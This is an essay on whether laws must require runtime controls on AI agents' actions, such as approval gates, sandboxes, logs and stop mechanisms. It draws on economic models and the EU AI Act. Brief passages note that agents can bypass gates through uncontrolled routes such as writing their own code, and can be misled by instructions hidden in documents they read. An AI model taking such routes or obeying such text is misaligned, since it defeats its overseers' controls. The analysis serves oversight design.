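# Whether Binding Legal Mandates Are Needed to Make Controls on AI Agents' Actions Effective

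## Controls on agents' actions, and what it means to require them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can send messages, move money, change files or run code. Action-level controls allow, block, delay, record or stop particular actions of this kind, as opposed to measures that shape a model's training or filter its text. Software companies already build such controls, and governments and standards bodies recommend some of them. People disagree about whether companies will use them properly unless the law requires it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "enforced", "effective" and "needed" mean.

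### One payment, from proposal to execution

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an agent as a language model combined with tools, a memory and a history of its actions so far. The model chooses the actions, their order and their number during the task, rather than following a sequence written in advance. The same agent may act differently when given the same task again.

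Ordinary software, which engineers have begun to call a harness, surrounds the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle this software runs. It gives the model the current state of the task, the model requests an action, the software carries out that action through a tool, and the result is added to what the model sees on the next round. Kaptein and colleagues call the model's request the proposed next action. At that point the action's type and inputs exist but its result does not, so a control placed there can prevent the action, while one placed later can only detect it.

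Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an insurer whose agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim at $4,800, but before the insurer pays, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, an amount that a senior employee must approve. The agent's approval was valid when it was given. If the insurer still relies on it, the insurer either underpays the claimant by $2,400 or pays $7,200 without senior review.

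The insurer here is the deployer, the company that uses the agent in its own operations. The provider is the company that developed the agent and put it on the market. The agent may run on a model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### What each control does to the payment

Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can reach. The claims agent might be allowed to read claim files and request payments, but not to edit the rules on who approves what. Kaptein and colleagues count this as real enforcement, since an agent cannot use a tool it has no access to. They also point out that ordinary permissions don't depend on what happened earlier in the task. The agent can still request a payment after the estimate changes, just as it could before. A $5,000 limit would stop a payment of $7,200, but not a payment of $4,800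 on a claim now worth more.

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a rule permits it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that checks every proposed action against a list of things the agent may never do, then against a list of things it may do without asking, and sends anything on neither list to a human. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with nearly the same rule as the insurer's. Orders above €5,000 wait for a person's approval, and the gate records the approval, the requester's identity and the time as evidence.

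A gate can still check a claim too early. If it passes the claim at $4,800 and never checks again, it will let the outdated payment through. Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate the approval, a recorded decision that the claim is payable, from an allowance, the controlling software's permission to pay it now. The allowance depends on the facts behind the approval. When the $7,200 estimate arrives, the software cancels the allowance, and the payment is held while the claim goes to a senior reviewer. One more check takes place immediately before the money moves. If the estimate later drops back to $4,800, the old allowance stays cancelled and the claim needs a new decision.

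A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. If the claims agent writes a small program to compare two repair estimates, the program can read the estimates inside the sandbox but cannot connect to the bank. The agent can therefore reach the bank only through the gate. The sandbox does not check whether the $4,800 approval is out of date. Huang and Zhou describe such barriers as nested, with limits on a single process at the centre, then on files, network access and rates of use, and finally on spending.

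An action log records what the agent did, under what authority and in what order. For the claim, it would show the first estimate, the approval and the rule behind it, the revision, the hold and the senior reviewer's decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says such a record must show who authorised the action, on what basis and for what purpose. Many logs would not show all of this. According to *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for digitally signed mandates for agents, ordinary application logs are nearly worthless in a dispute or an audit because they are incomplete and can be altered later. A log does not prevent any action by itself, but the gate in Bhadane and colleagues' design depends on one, because the software detects an outdated approval by reading later entries.

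Stop mechanisms halt the agent's whole run rather than one action. Some are automatic, such as the limits on steps, cost and time that Zhou and colleagues list, without which an agent can cycle indefinitely. Others are triggered by a person. If a storm has just made a hundred estimates out of date, for example, the claims manager may want to freeze every payment before reviewing them. If the bank has already moved the money for a claim, the stop is too late for that claim, and the insurer has to ask for the money back.

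### Two meanings of "enforced"

Suppose the insurer only writes the $5,000 rule into the agent's instructions. The agent will probably obey most of the time. But Kaptein and colleagues stress that an instruction makes a bad action less likely without preventing it. Nothing blocks the payment if the model proposes it anyway, or if text in the claim file misleads the model. They call compliance voluntary when the agent can choose whether to consult the controlling software, and enforced when every action must pass through that software before reaching the agent's tools. They argue that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees.

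Technical enforcement in this sense depends largely on who holds the credentials. In the design of Bhadane and colleagues, the agent has no credentials for the bank. Separate software holds them and will not pay without a current allowance. Both papers limit the guarantee to actions that take the controlled route. An agent that can write and run code might find another route, as might an employee who edits the payments database by hand. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the controlling software breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues would have it block every action by default wherever the guarantee is a regulatory requirement.

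Both groups have a commercial stake in the argument. Kaptein and Khan are at Kyvvu, which builds a product of this type, and some of the people behind the insurance example work for a vendor. The paper describes agents calling Kyvvu's engine before each step. This counts as enforcement under the definition only if the surrounding software makes the call and the agent cannot skip it.

The legal sense of "enforced" concerns the company and not the agent. A binding mandate is a legal duty to have or operate a control, backed by a penalty, an order or loss of market access. The word "voluntary" shifts in the same way. Engineers use it of an agent that may skip the check, lawyers of a company that may decline to install it. For the claims agent, the technical and legal senses combine in every possible way:

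| | The law obliges the insurer to have the gate | No law obliges the insurer to have it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cannot skip the gate** | The payment waits for a senior reviewer, and the insurer may not lawfully remove the gate | The payment waits, for as long as the insurer chooses to keep the gate |
| **The agent can skip the gate** | The payment may go out, and a regulator may fine the insurer afterwards | The payment may go out, and anyone harmed has to rely on a contract or a lawsuit |

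An insurer under no legal duty may well have an excellent gate, since overpaying claims costs it money, but it may also remove the gate next quarter to settle claims faster. Consumer lending in the United States offers a real case of the opposite mismatch, where a duty was in force but the tools on sale did not fulfil it. Lenders there must be able to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, reports that most agent frameworks kept logs good enough for finding bugs, but that in a production deployment none produced a record of each decision that could satisfy the disclosure duty unless someone built extra software.

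### From guidance to fines

A voluntary framework is guidance, a standard or a pledge that no law obliges anyone to adopt. The weakest form is published advice, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which includes traceability among its requirements. The insurer faces no penalty for ignoring either.

A public pledge puts a company's reputation at stake. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, with a board-level committee to review progress. President Donald Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's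 voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the signatories have since set themselves a deadline of 31 December to hire outside auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

In an earlier round of pledges, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither pledge covers the insurer, which trains no frontier models and did not sign either one.

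Contracts give a particular party the right to insist on a control. The insurer's bank or its reinsurer could demand senior review above $5,000 and withdraw its service if the insurer dropped the rule. Liability applies after the event, when a claimant who lost money could sue for negligence. The court would judge the insurer against a standard of care, the level of caution it expects of a reasonable company. Developers already face this pressure. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

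Legislators can also reward a practice without making it compulsory. A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalty if the company follows a named practice. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, a product that meets a recognised technical standard counts as meeting the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

Statutory duties with fines are the strongest form of requirement. The EU's AI Act, for instance, contains separate duties on logging and human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that a company can keep a log without arranging for anyone to oversee the system. More generally, a mandate for one control does not require the other four.

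### Present, working, and reducing harm

A control can be effective in three senses, each harder to establish than the one before. It is present if the insurer has installed the gate and left it switched on. Products often let the user turn controls off. Huang and Zhou note that the permission settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, range from asking before anything dangerous to having no gates at all. The control works when triggered if the $7,200 estimate actually holds up the payment. It reduces harm if, over a year, people lose less than they would have without it, counting any harm the gate itself causes, such as honest claimants waiting weeks for a reviewer.

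People often treat evidence for one step as if it settled the next. Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases through their design and through a comparison version that checked each approval only once. Fifteen approvals went out of date after the first check. The full design identified all 15, held 14 of the actions and compensated for the one that had already gone through. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given the final facts, 15 took effect under the single check and one under the full design.

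That is fairly weak evidence about whether the control works when triggered, because the authors, as they acknowledge, wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison that could not check an action a second time. It does not show whether insurers would install the control. The same replay also gives a reason for caution about harm. The number of actions sent to a human rose from 5 out of 43 to 14 out of 43, and Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts click approve by reflex, so a gate can work as designed and still send decisions to someone who has stopped reading them.

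A mandate is helpful if it makes effective controls more common than they would otherwise be, sufficient if passing it is enough to bring them about, and needed if they will not come about without it. A law that required senior review above $5,000 could be helpful without being needed, if most insurers already had that review and the law made the rest adopt it. It could also be needed without being sufficient, if no insurer adopted the review until the law passed and many then complied only on paper. If similar controls spread and worked in one industry without any legal duty, that would show that mandates are not always needed. It would not show that AI agents can do without one, since the harm from failures may fall on different people.

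### The case for mandates as four claims

The argument that controls on agents need a binding mandate depends on four claims. Evidence could support or undermine each of them, and sceptics have an answer to all four.

- **(a) The controls work when companies use them.** Sceptics answer that capable agents get round barriers and tired reviewers wave requests through, so a law would compel a ritual.
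- **(b) Companies under-use the controls when nothing compels them.** Sceptics answer that a company whose agent misbehaves loses money and customers, and that this is reason enough to act.
- **(c) A legal duty changes what companies do and how much harm results.** Sceptics answer that it produces paperwork about whatever risks the legislators had in mind when they drafted it.
- **(d) Nothing short of a mandate does as well.** Sceptics answer that liability, contracts and shared standards can achieve as much and adapt faster.

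A mandate is needed only if all four conditions hold. If (a) is false, a mandate would make companies install something useless, and if (b) is false, it would require what they would have done anyway. If only (d) is false, a mandate is helpful but not needed, and the choice between it and an alternative such as stricter liability depends on cost and speed.

A familiar economic argument supports claim (b). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the operator of an agent pays for the logging and the gates, while users and third parties who had no part in the decision bear the harm when these are missing. This applies to the claims agent if the outdated approval leads to an underpayment, because the claimant bears the loss and may never find out. It does not apply if the approval leads to an overpayment, because the insurer then loses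 its own money and has a strong reason to build the gate.

Sceptics of mandates can cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that independently developed agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, had converged on much the same sandboxes, approval gates and logs. They attribute this to what it takes to run an agent reliably and do not mention legal pressure. However, Codex and Claude Code are both products of large developers, and deployers do not always leave built-in controls switched on.

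AI safety advocates and some policy scholars argue for binding rules. Wheeler takes this position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, says that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Because he names liability alongside regulation, Pascal endorses something close to (b) without committing himself to (d). Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", and he expects rules adopted by a single country to fail for the same reason.

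The Trump administration is on the other side. The president opposes federal legislation and has praised the developers' "self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the September pledge a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered.

The developers' position is less clear. Their chief executives signed the voluntary pledge, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have called for greater oversight of the technology, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI backed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development. Vendors of control software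 have an interest in a mandate because it would bring them customers.

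## Economic models of when companies adopt controls without being forced

The usual argument for claim (b), that companies under-use controls, relies on what economists call externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision that caused them. Most of the relevant models concern pollution, accidents or the race to develop AI, and few describe gates or logs directly.

### Who pays for the gate and who bears the loss

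A hypothetical company runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. A gate would cut that chance to 0.5% and cost $100,000 a year. The expected loss would fall by $150,000 a year, from $200,000 to $50,000. After subtracting the cost of the gate, society as a whole would gain $50,000 a year.

If the company would bear only 30% of a loss, with customers and strangers bearing the rest, the gate saves it $45,000. That is less than the gate costs, so the company doesn't adopt it. If the company would bear 80%, the gate saves it $120,000, and it adopts the gate without any law. The company's decision changes when its share of the loss reaches two-thirds.

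The company that bears 30% is $55,000 a year worse off with the gate than without it, and a fine can make up the difference. If a regulator detects 10% of violations, the fine has to be at least $550,000, because a 10% chance of paying that sum has an expected cost of $55,000. If the regulator detects only 2%, the fine has to be at least $2.75 million, which a small company may not have. A mandate with few inspections may therefore change very little.

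The case for law is therefore stronger when an agent breaks into somebody else's servers than when it deletes the deployer's own customer database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, argues that market forces control a risk well when both developers and customers want it controlled. Tao's example is cybersecurity, because few people would choose an insecure system, but the paper offers no data for this. For risks that markets handle badly, Tao still wants a minimum set of mandates, including human intervention options and limits on AI systems' access to resources.

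The incentives also differ between provider and deployer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each company over the access fee. The companies also invest in safety and compete for customers. Accidents cost only the companies, so the provider gains from safety only through higher fees.

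In this model, competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because its investment benefits every deployer but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they do not end up doing so because each negotiates its fee separately.

This gives the sceptics of mandates some support where deployers are concerned, but only to a limited extent. Tsoy's safety investment is extra training data, not a control on actions. The accident costs that motivate deployers include regulatory penalties as well as lost reputation, so some of the "market" incentive comes from law. The main welfare measure also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, which is the harm the externality argument is about.

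### Lawsuits or rules

The externality argument is a reason to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but it doesn't show that a mandate is the best way to do so. If courts made the company in the example compensate every victim in full, it would bear 100% of the loss and install the gate without a mandate.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party responsible can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A year earlier, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put the first three into a formal model. A party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident with harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

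*x + p(x)h*.

Under liability, the party instead minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the party's assets. It takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or its assets are smaller than the harm. Regulation avoids that problem but has another. The regulator does not know each party's *h*, so it sets one standard for everybody, suited to the average risk.

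Deployers know some of the risks of AI agents better than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. An insurer, for example, knows which of its payouts could go badly wrong, and a regulator mostly does not. But a flaw in a widely used model may cause one odd incident at each of fifty deployers. None of them would see a pattern, but a regulator that collected incident reports could. Shavell's model covers this in an extension where the regulator knows something about the harm that the parties don't. Parties that underestimate the danger then take even less care under liability alone.

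Companies' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to favour regulation, especially for small companies. A start-up with $2 million in assets cannot lose more than $2 million, however large the court's award. The gate in the example would save it 1.5% of that sum, or $30,000 a year, which is less than the gate costs, so the start-up would not adopt it even if victims were certain to sue. Agents may make such cases common, because a company with few assets can give an agent access to accounts and systems worth far more than the company. Large developers could pay for a $10 million loss but not for a catastrophe.

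The chance that a company will escape suit also favors a mandate. Shavell was thinking of harms that are spread across many people or hard to trace, such as pollution. Few claimants would sue over an underpayment of $2,400, even if they noticed it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that when several agents interact, causation is so hard to attribute that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers liable for many of the resulting harms without significant changes to liability law. An action log would help victims prove their case, which gives a careless company a reason to keep a poor log. This reasoning supports mandating logs more strongly than mandating gates, because good logs would make lawsuits over missing gates more likely to succeed.

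The strongest argument for liability is its lower administrative cost. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell observes that courts examine a company's care only after harm occurs, while regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not there has been harm. Without the gate, the company in the example has an accident about once in fifty years, so a regulator that inspected it annually would make about fifty inspections for every court case. If each inspection cost more than $50,000, the inspections would cancel the entire social gain from the gate.

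In Shavell's 1983 model, combining regulation with liability works best when liability gives companies some incentive to take care but not a full one. The legal minimum can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. When liability is very weak, regulation alone does just as well as the combination. For AI agents, the combination might be a law that requires logs and a stop mechanism but lets each deployer set its own approval limits and bear the legal risk.

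### Agreements made under threat of a law

Companies may also adopt a control to prevent a law that would cost them more. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a polluting firm and a regulator who can agree on a reduction in pollution, knowing that the legislature may act if they fail. With a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally agrees to cut more when legislation is more likely. If the threat is strong enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

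In the gate example, suppose a law would require a more rigid gate that costs $200,000 a year and works no better. The company that bears 30% of losses would be $155,000 a year worse off under the law, but only $55,000 worse off with a gate of its own choosing. If installing the cheaper gate is sure to prevent the law, the company will install it once it thinks the law has more than about a 35% chance of passing.

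When several companies could prevent a law by acting voluntarily, each would prefer that the others do it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16, and threatens both firms with a tax of $4 a unit if they miss the target. If both cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one cuts, it has to go down to 6 units to meet the target and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 units and earns $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

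A firm will take part if it expects its rival to refuse, because $84 is better than $64, but it will refuse if it expects its rival to take part. So one firm makes the whole cut, and the industry still meets the target. This costs more than necessary, because the two firms together earn $184, compared with $192 before tax if they shared the cut equally.

This result is encouraging for voluntary action, but it depends on a regulator who can measure total emissions and will actually impose the tax. Nobody has a comparable measure of how many agents run behind working gates. Also, one firm's extra cut in pollution makes up for another's refusal, but if a company switched off its gate, it could do harm that its rivals' gates would not offset.

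*Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2005) shows that a well-designed threat of a tax can cut pollution at the lowest total cost without anyone ever paying the tax. If controls on AI agents spread this way, they would require the prospect of a mandate but not the mandate itself. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review, cites some scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat. President Trump's opposition to federal legislation weakens the threat of a mandate in the United States, though other legislatures can still threaten one.

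### Races between developers

Competition could make a company drop a control that it would otherwise want. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Two teams race towards a large prize. Each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

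With the paper's parameter values, a team that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is 60%, the average payoff per round works out as follows:

| | The rival takes precautions | The rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **The team takes precautions** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **The team skips them** | 61 | 31 |

At this speed advantage, when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each team does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both took them. Above that range, teams learn to take precautions without outside pressure. Below it, the two teams do better overall if both skip them.

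Punishing every team that skips precautions can lead to what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They find that effective punishment that places little burden on the punisher also makes teams cautious at low levels of risk, where caution makes them worse off. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only when the risk is high, but it may not know the risk early in a technology's life.

An alternative to relying on punishment alone lets teams choose whether to promise to take safety precautions. If two teams promise and one breaks the promise, the other team or an outside institution slows the violator's development. Teams that never promised face no penalty, but they gain no head start, because teams willing to promise also skip precautions when competing against them. Compared with punishment alone, this arrangement improves safety at intermediate levels of risk when punishment is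 not very efficient, and it does not restrict low-risk innovation.

The result depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, only the team that took the risk loses anything, so it omits the externality behind the case for mandates, which is harm to bystanders. Adding victims outside the race would shrink the range in which risk-taking is good for everyone, and might remove it.

The commitments also stop being voluntary once a team makes one, because violations are then visible and sanctioned. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to secure compliance. When punishment is inefficient, some teams promise safety and then cheat. The White House pledge of September 2026 has no stated penalties, so it resembles that weaker case more than the one in which commitments succeed.

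*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to that pledge. In the model, three developers choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. In the baseline, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

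Gan also separates two reasons that developers move fast. Each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and each wants to win the commercial prize. If every developer had to count the full danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each still ignored two-thirds of the danger, the chance would be 12%. In this model, making developers answer for all the harm they cause achieves less than a common rule, which is evidence for claim (d). One developer slowing down alone achieves far less than a rule for all three, and a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

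These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then sets the strength of the contest so that the developers choose the assumed speed. The model also covers the pace of research, not what agents may do. Its most relevant result for controls comes from raising the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the developers respond by racing faster. A compulsory safety measure could therefore help even if faster racing offset part of its effect.

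Ordinary deployers compete for customers. If $60,000 of the gate's $100,000 cost in the first example were business lost to rivals that settle claims faster, a rule that bound every rival would remove most of that loss. The gate would then cost about $40,000 and save $45,000, so a company that would not install the gate on its own would gain from a law that required everyone to install it. This may be one reason some developers ask for regulation. A less flattering reason, which Han and colleagues also raise, is that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to compete with big companies.

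### Reputation, customers and insurance

Sceptics of mandates reply that a careless company loses its reputation. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) test this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, using a model with no government. Developers make safe or unsafe products. Users either always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two media outlets, a free one that guesses at random and a costly one that investigates. Safe products spread in some conditions, but not if the reporting is too unreliable or if investigation or safety costs too much.

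The payoffs show how much depends on accuracy. If all users follow the investigating outlet and it is right with probability *q*, a developer gains from being safe only if

*(2q − 1) × the value of being adopted > the extra cost of safety*.

When reports are right 90% of the time, it is worth spending up to 80% of the value of adoption on safety. That figure falls to 20% at 60% accuracy and to zero at 50%. The paper mentions some successes of press coverage, such as Apple making its review of Siri recordings opt-in after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to them.

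Hidden failures are the main difficulty for this argument. Journalists can find a chatbot that recommends glue on pizza more easily than a small, steady error in insurance payments. Also, the people at risk in the model are users, who can refuse the product, whereas a stranger whose server is damaged by an agent may not be a customer and so has no purchases to withhold.

Two models suggest that users' caution is not enough when enforcement is weak. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can monitor its system's outputs, but unsafe development can still persist or even dominate when punishment is weak. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) follows companies, users and regulators from 64 starting mixes of behaviour. With weak rewards and penalties, all 64 ended without cooperation. Neither result is very surprising,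 because the modellers choose the strength of enforcement, which directly affects what companies earn.

Insurers could reward controls with lower premiums, and supporters of this idea value insurers' ability to gather information and experiment. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the company in the example owes 30% of a loss, the gate lowers the insurer's expected payments by $45,000 a year, and a discount of that size still does not cover the gate's cost. Insurers can alert a company to a risk that it underestimates, but their premiums will not reflect harm for which the company is not liable. This example does not show how far insurers and courts demand controls in practice.

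### What a wrong or outdated rule costs

The strongest general argument against mandates is that legislators don't know how much risk each company poses. In Shavell's model, a uniform standard makes low-risk parties spend too much on care and lets high-risk parties spend too little. Suppose a second company is identical to the first, except that its agent could cause a loss of only $2 million. Its gate would save society $30,000 a year but cost $100,000, for a net loss of $70,000. A law that covered both companies would do more harm than good, because the first company's gate produces a net gain of only $50,000. The law would benefit society overall only if at least 58% of the companies it covered were of the riskier kind.

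Rules also become outdated. If agents learned to get around the gate, and it then cut the chance of a loss only from 2% to 1.5%, it would reduce expected losses by $50,000 a year but still cost $100,000. A company would replace the gate if it were free to, but a detailed mandate would force it to keep the gate until the legislature changed the law. The same would be true if approval fatigue weakened the gate that much.

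A badly placed rule might reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it. Weak rules that bind only the specialists can lower safety, possibly because the creator leaves more of the work to them. Stronger rules on both can improve safety and performance together, since each side can then rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, but a very strict one can lead deployers to give up the technology or the provider to leave the market.

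Waiting to legislate still carries risks. Han and colleagues cite the well-known dilemma that people cannot predict a new technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. Suppose a mandate gains society $50,000 a year per company if the original gate works and wastes $100,000 if it doesn't. Passing the law now is worthwhile in expectation if legislators put the chance of failure below one in three. They should require a lower chance of failure if they are slow to repeal bad laws, and should accept a higher one if the loss the gate is meant to prevent would be irreversible.

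### Figures the models have to assume

Models can show that an argument is consistent and which quantities it depends on, but not how large those quantities are. None of these papers measures how often agents cause serious losses, how much of the loss falls on outsiders, or how many violations an inspector would find. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Gan's model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed if the period of rapid progress is shorter than about 13 months.

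The models also tend to assume claim (a), usually by treating safety as something a company buys, with a known effect. They assume that companies respond to payoffs, either by calculation or by copying whoever does best. Only a record of companies' conduct can confirm that assumption. Small errors in the inputs can also change the predicted decision. The company in the first example refuses the gate if it bears 60% of the loss and installs it if it bears 70%.

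## What laws in force and proposed laws require of an agent's actions

In the economic models, a mandate is an order to install a particular control. Legislators writing AI laws have mostly instead identified uses of AI that could seriously harm people, required systems built for those uses to have certain properties, and let the provider decide how to build them in. How the law treats an agent therefore depends first on its intended use, and only then on its actions.

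### The EU AI Act, article by article

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this a deliberate choice. The Act regulates AI systems regardless of their architecture, and agents fully meet its definition of an AI system. But its most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or credit scoring.

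Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them by design as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't specify which controls to use, so a provider worried that its agent will send damaging emails could add an approval gate, remove the email tool or train the model further.

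Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and that the records help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. It does not require a record of who authorised each action and why. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended and who checked the results.

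Article 14 covers human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents, sets out the article's main requirements. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The article requires that people have these abilities, but it generally does not require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it.

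Remote biometric identification is again the exception. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. This is a true approval gate, and it shows that legislators could write a rule for a single action.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness may include "backup or fail-safe plans". The provider must also protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for this article would have to address an agent's privileges in the system's architecture, so that something other than the language model limits what the agent can reach. That would amount to a duty to use permissions, but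 they infer this duty from the article, which does not state it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy means much for many agents. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single decision is correct.

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's operation. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A provider or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the maximum is whichever is higher.

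### What applies in December 2026

None of these five articles binds anyone yet. Under the original timetable in *Article 113*, the bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and most other duties, including those for Annex III systems, from 2 August 2026. The EU changed the August 2026 date through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

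The Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the late arrival of technical standards as a key reason for the delay. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, and it added two prohibited practices.

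The rules that do apply have little to do with an agent's individual actions. The bans cover practices such as harmful manipulation, whether or not an agent carries them out. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. These require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code for those providers lists loss of control among these risks, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that it contains no specific measures, such as emergency stops, for controlling agents.

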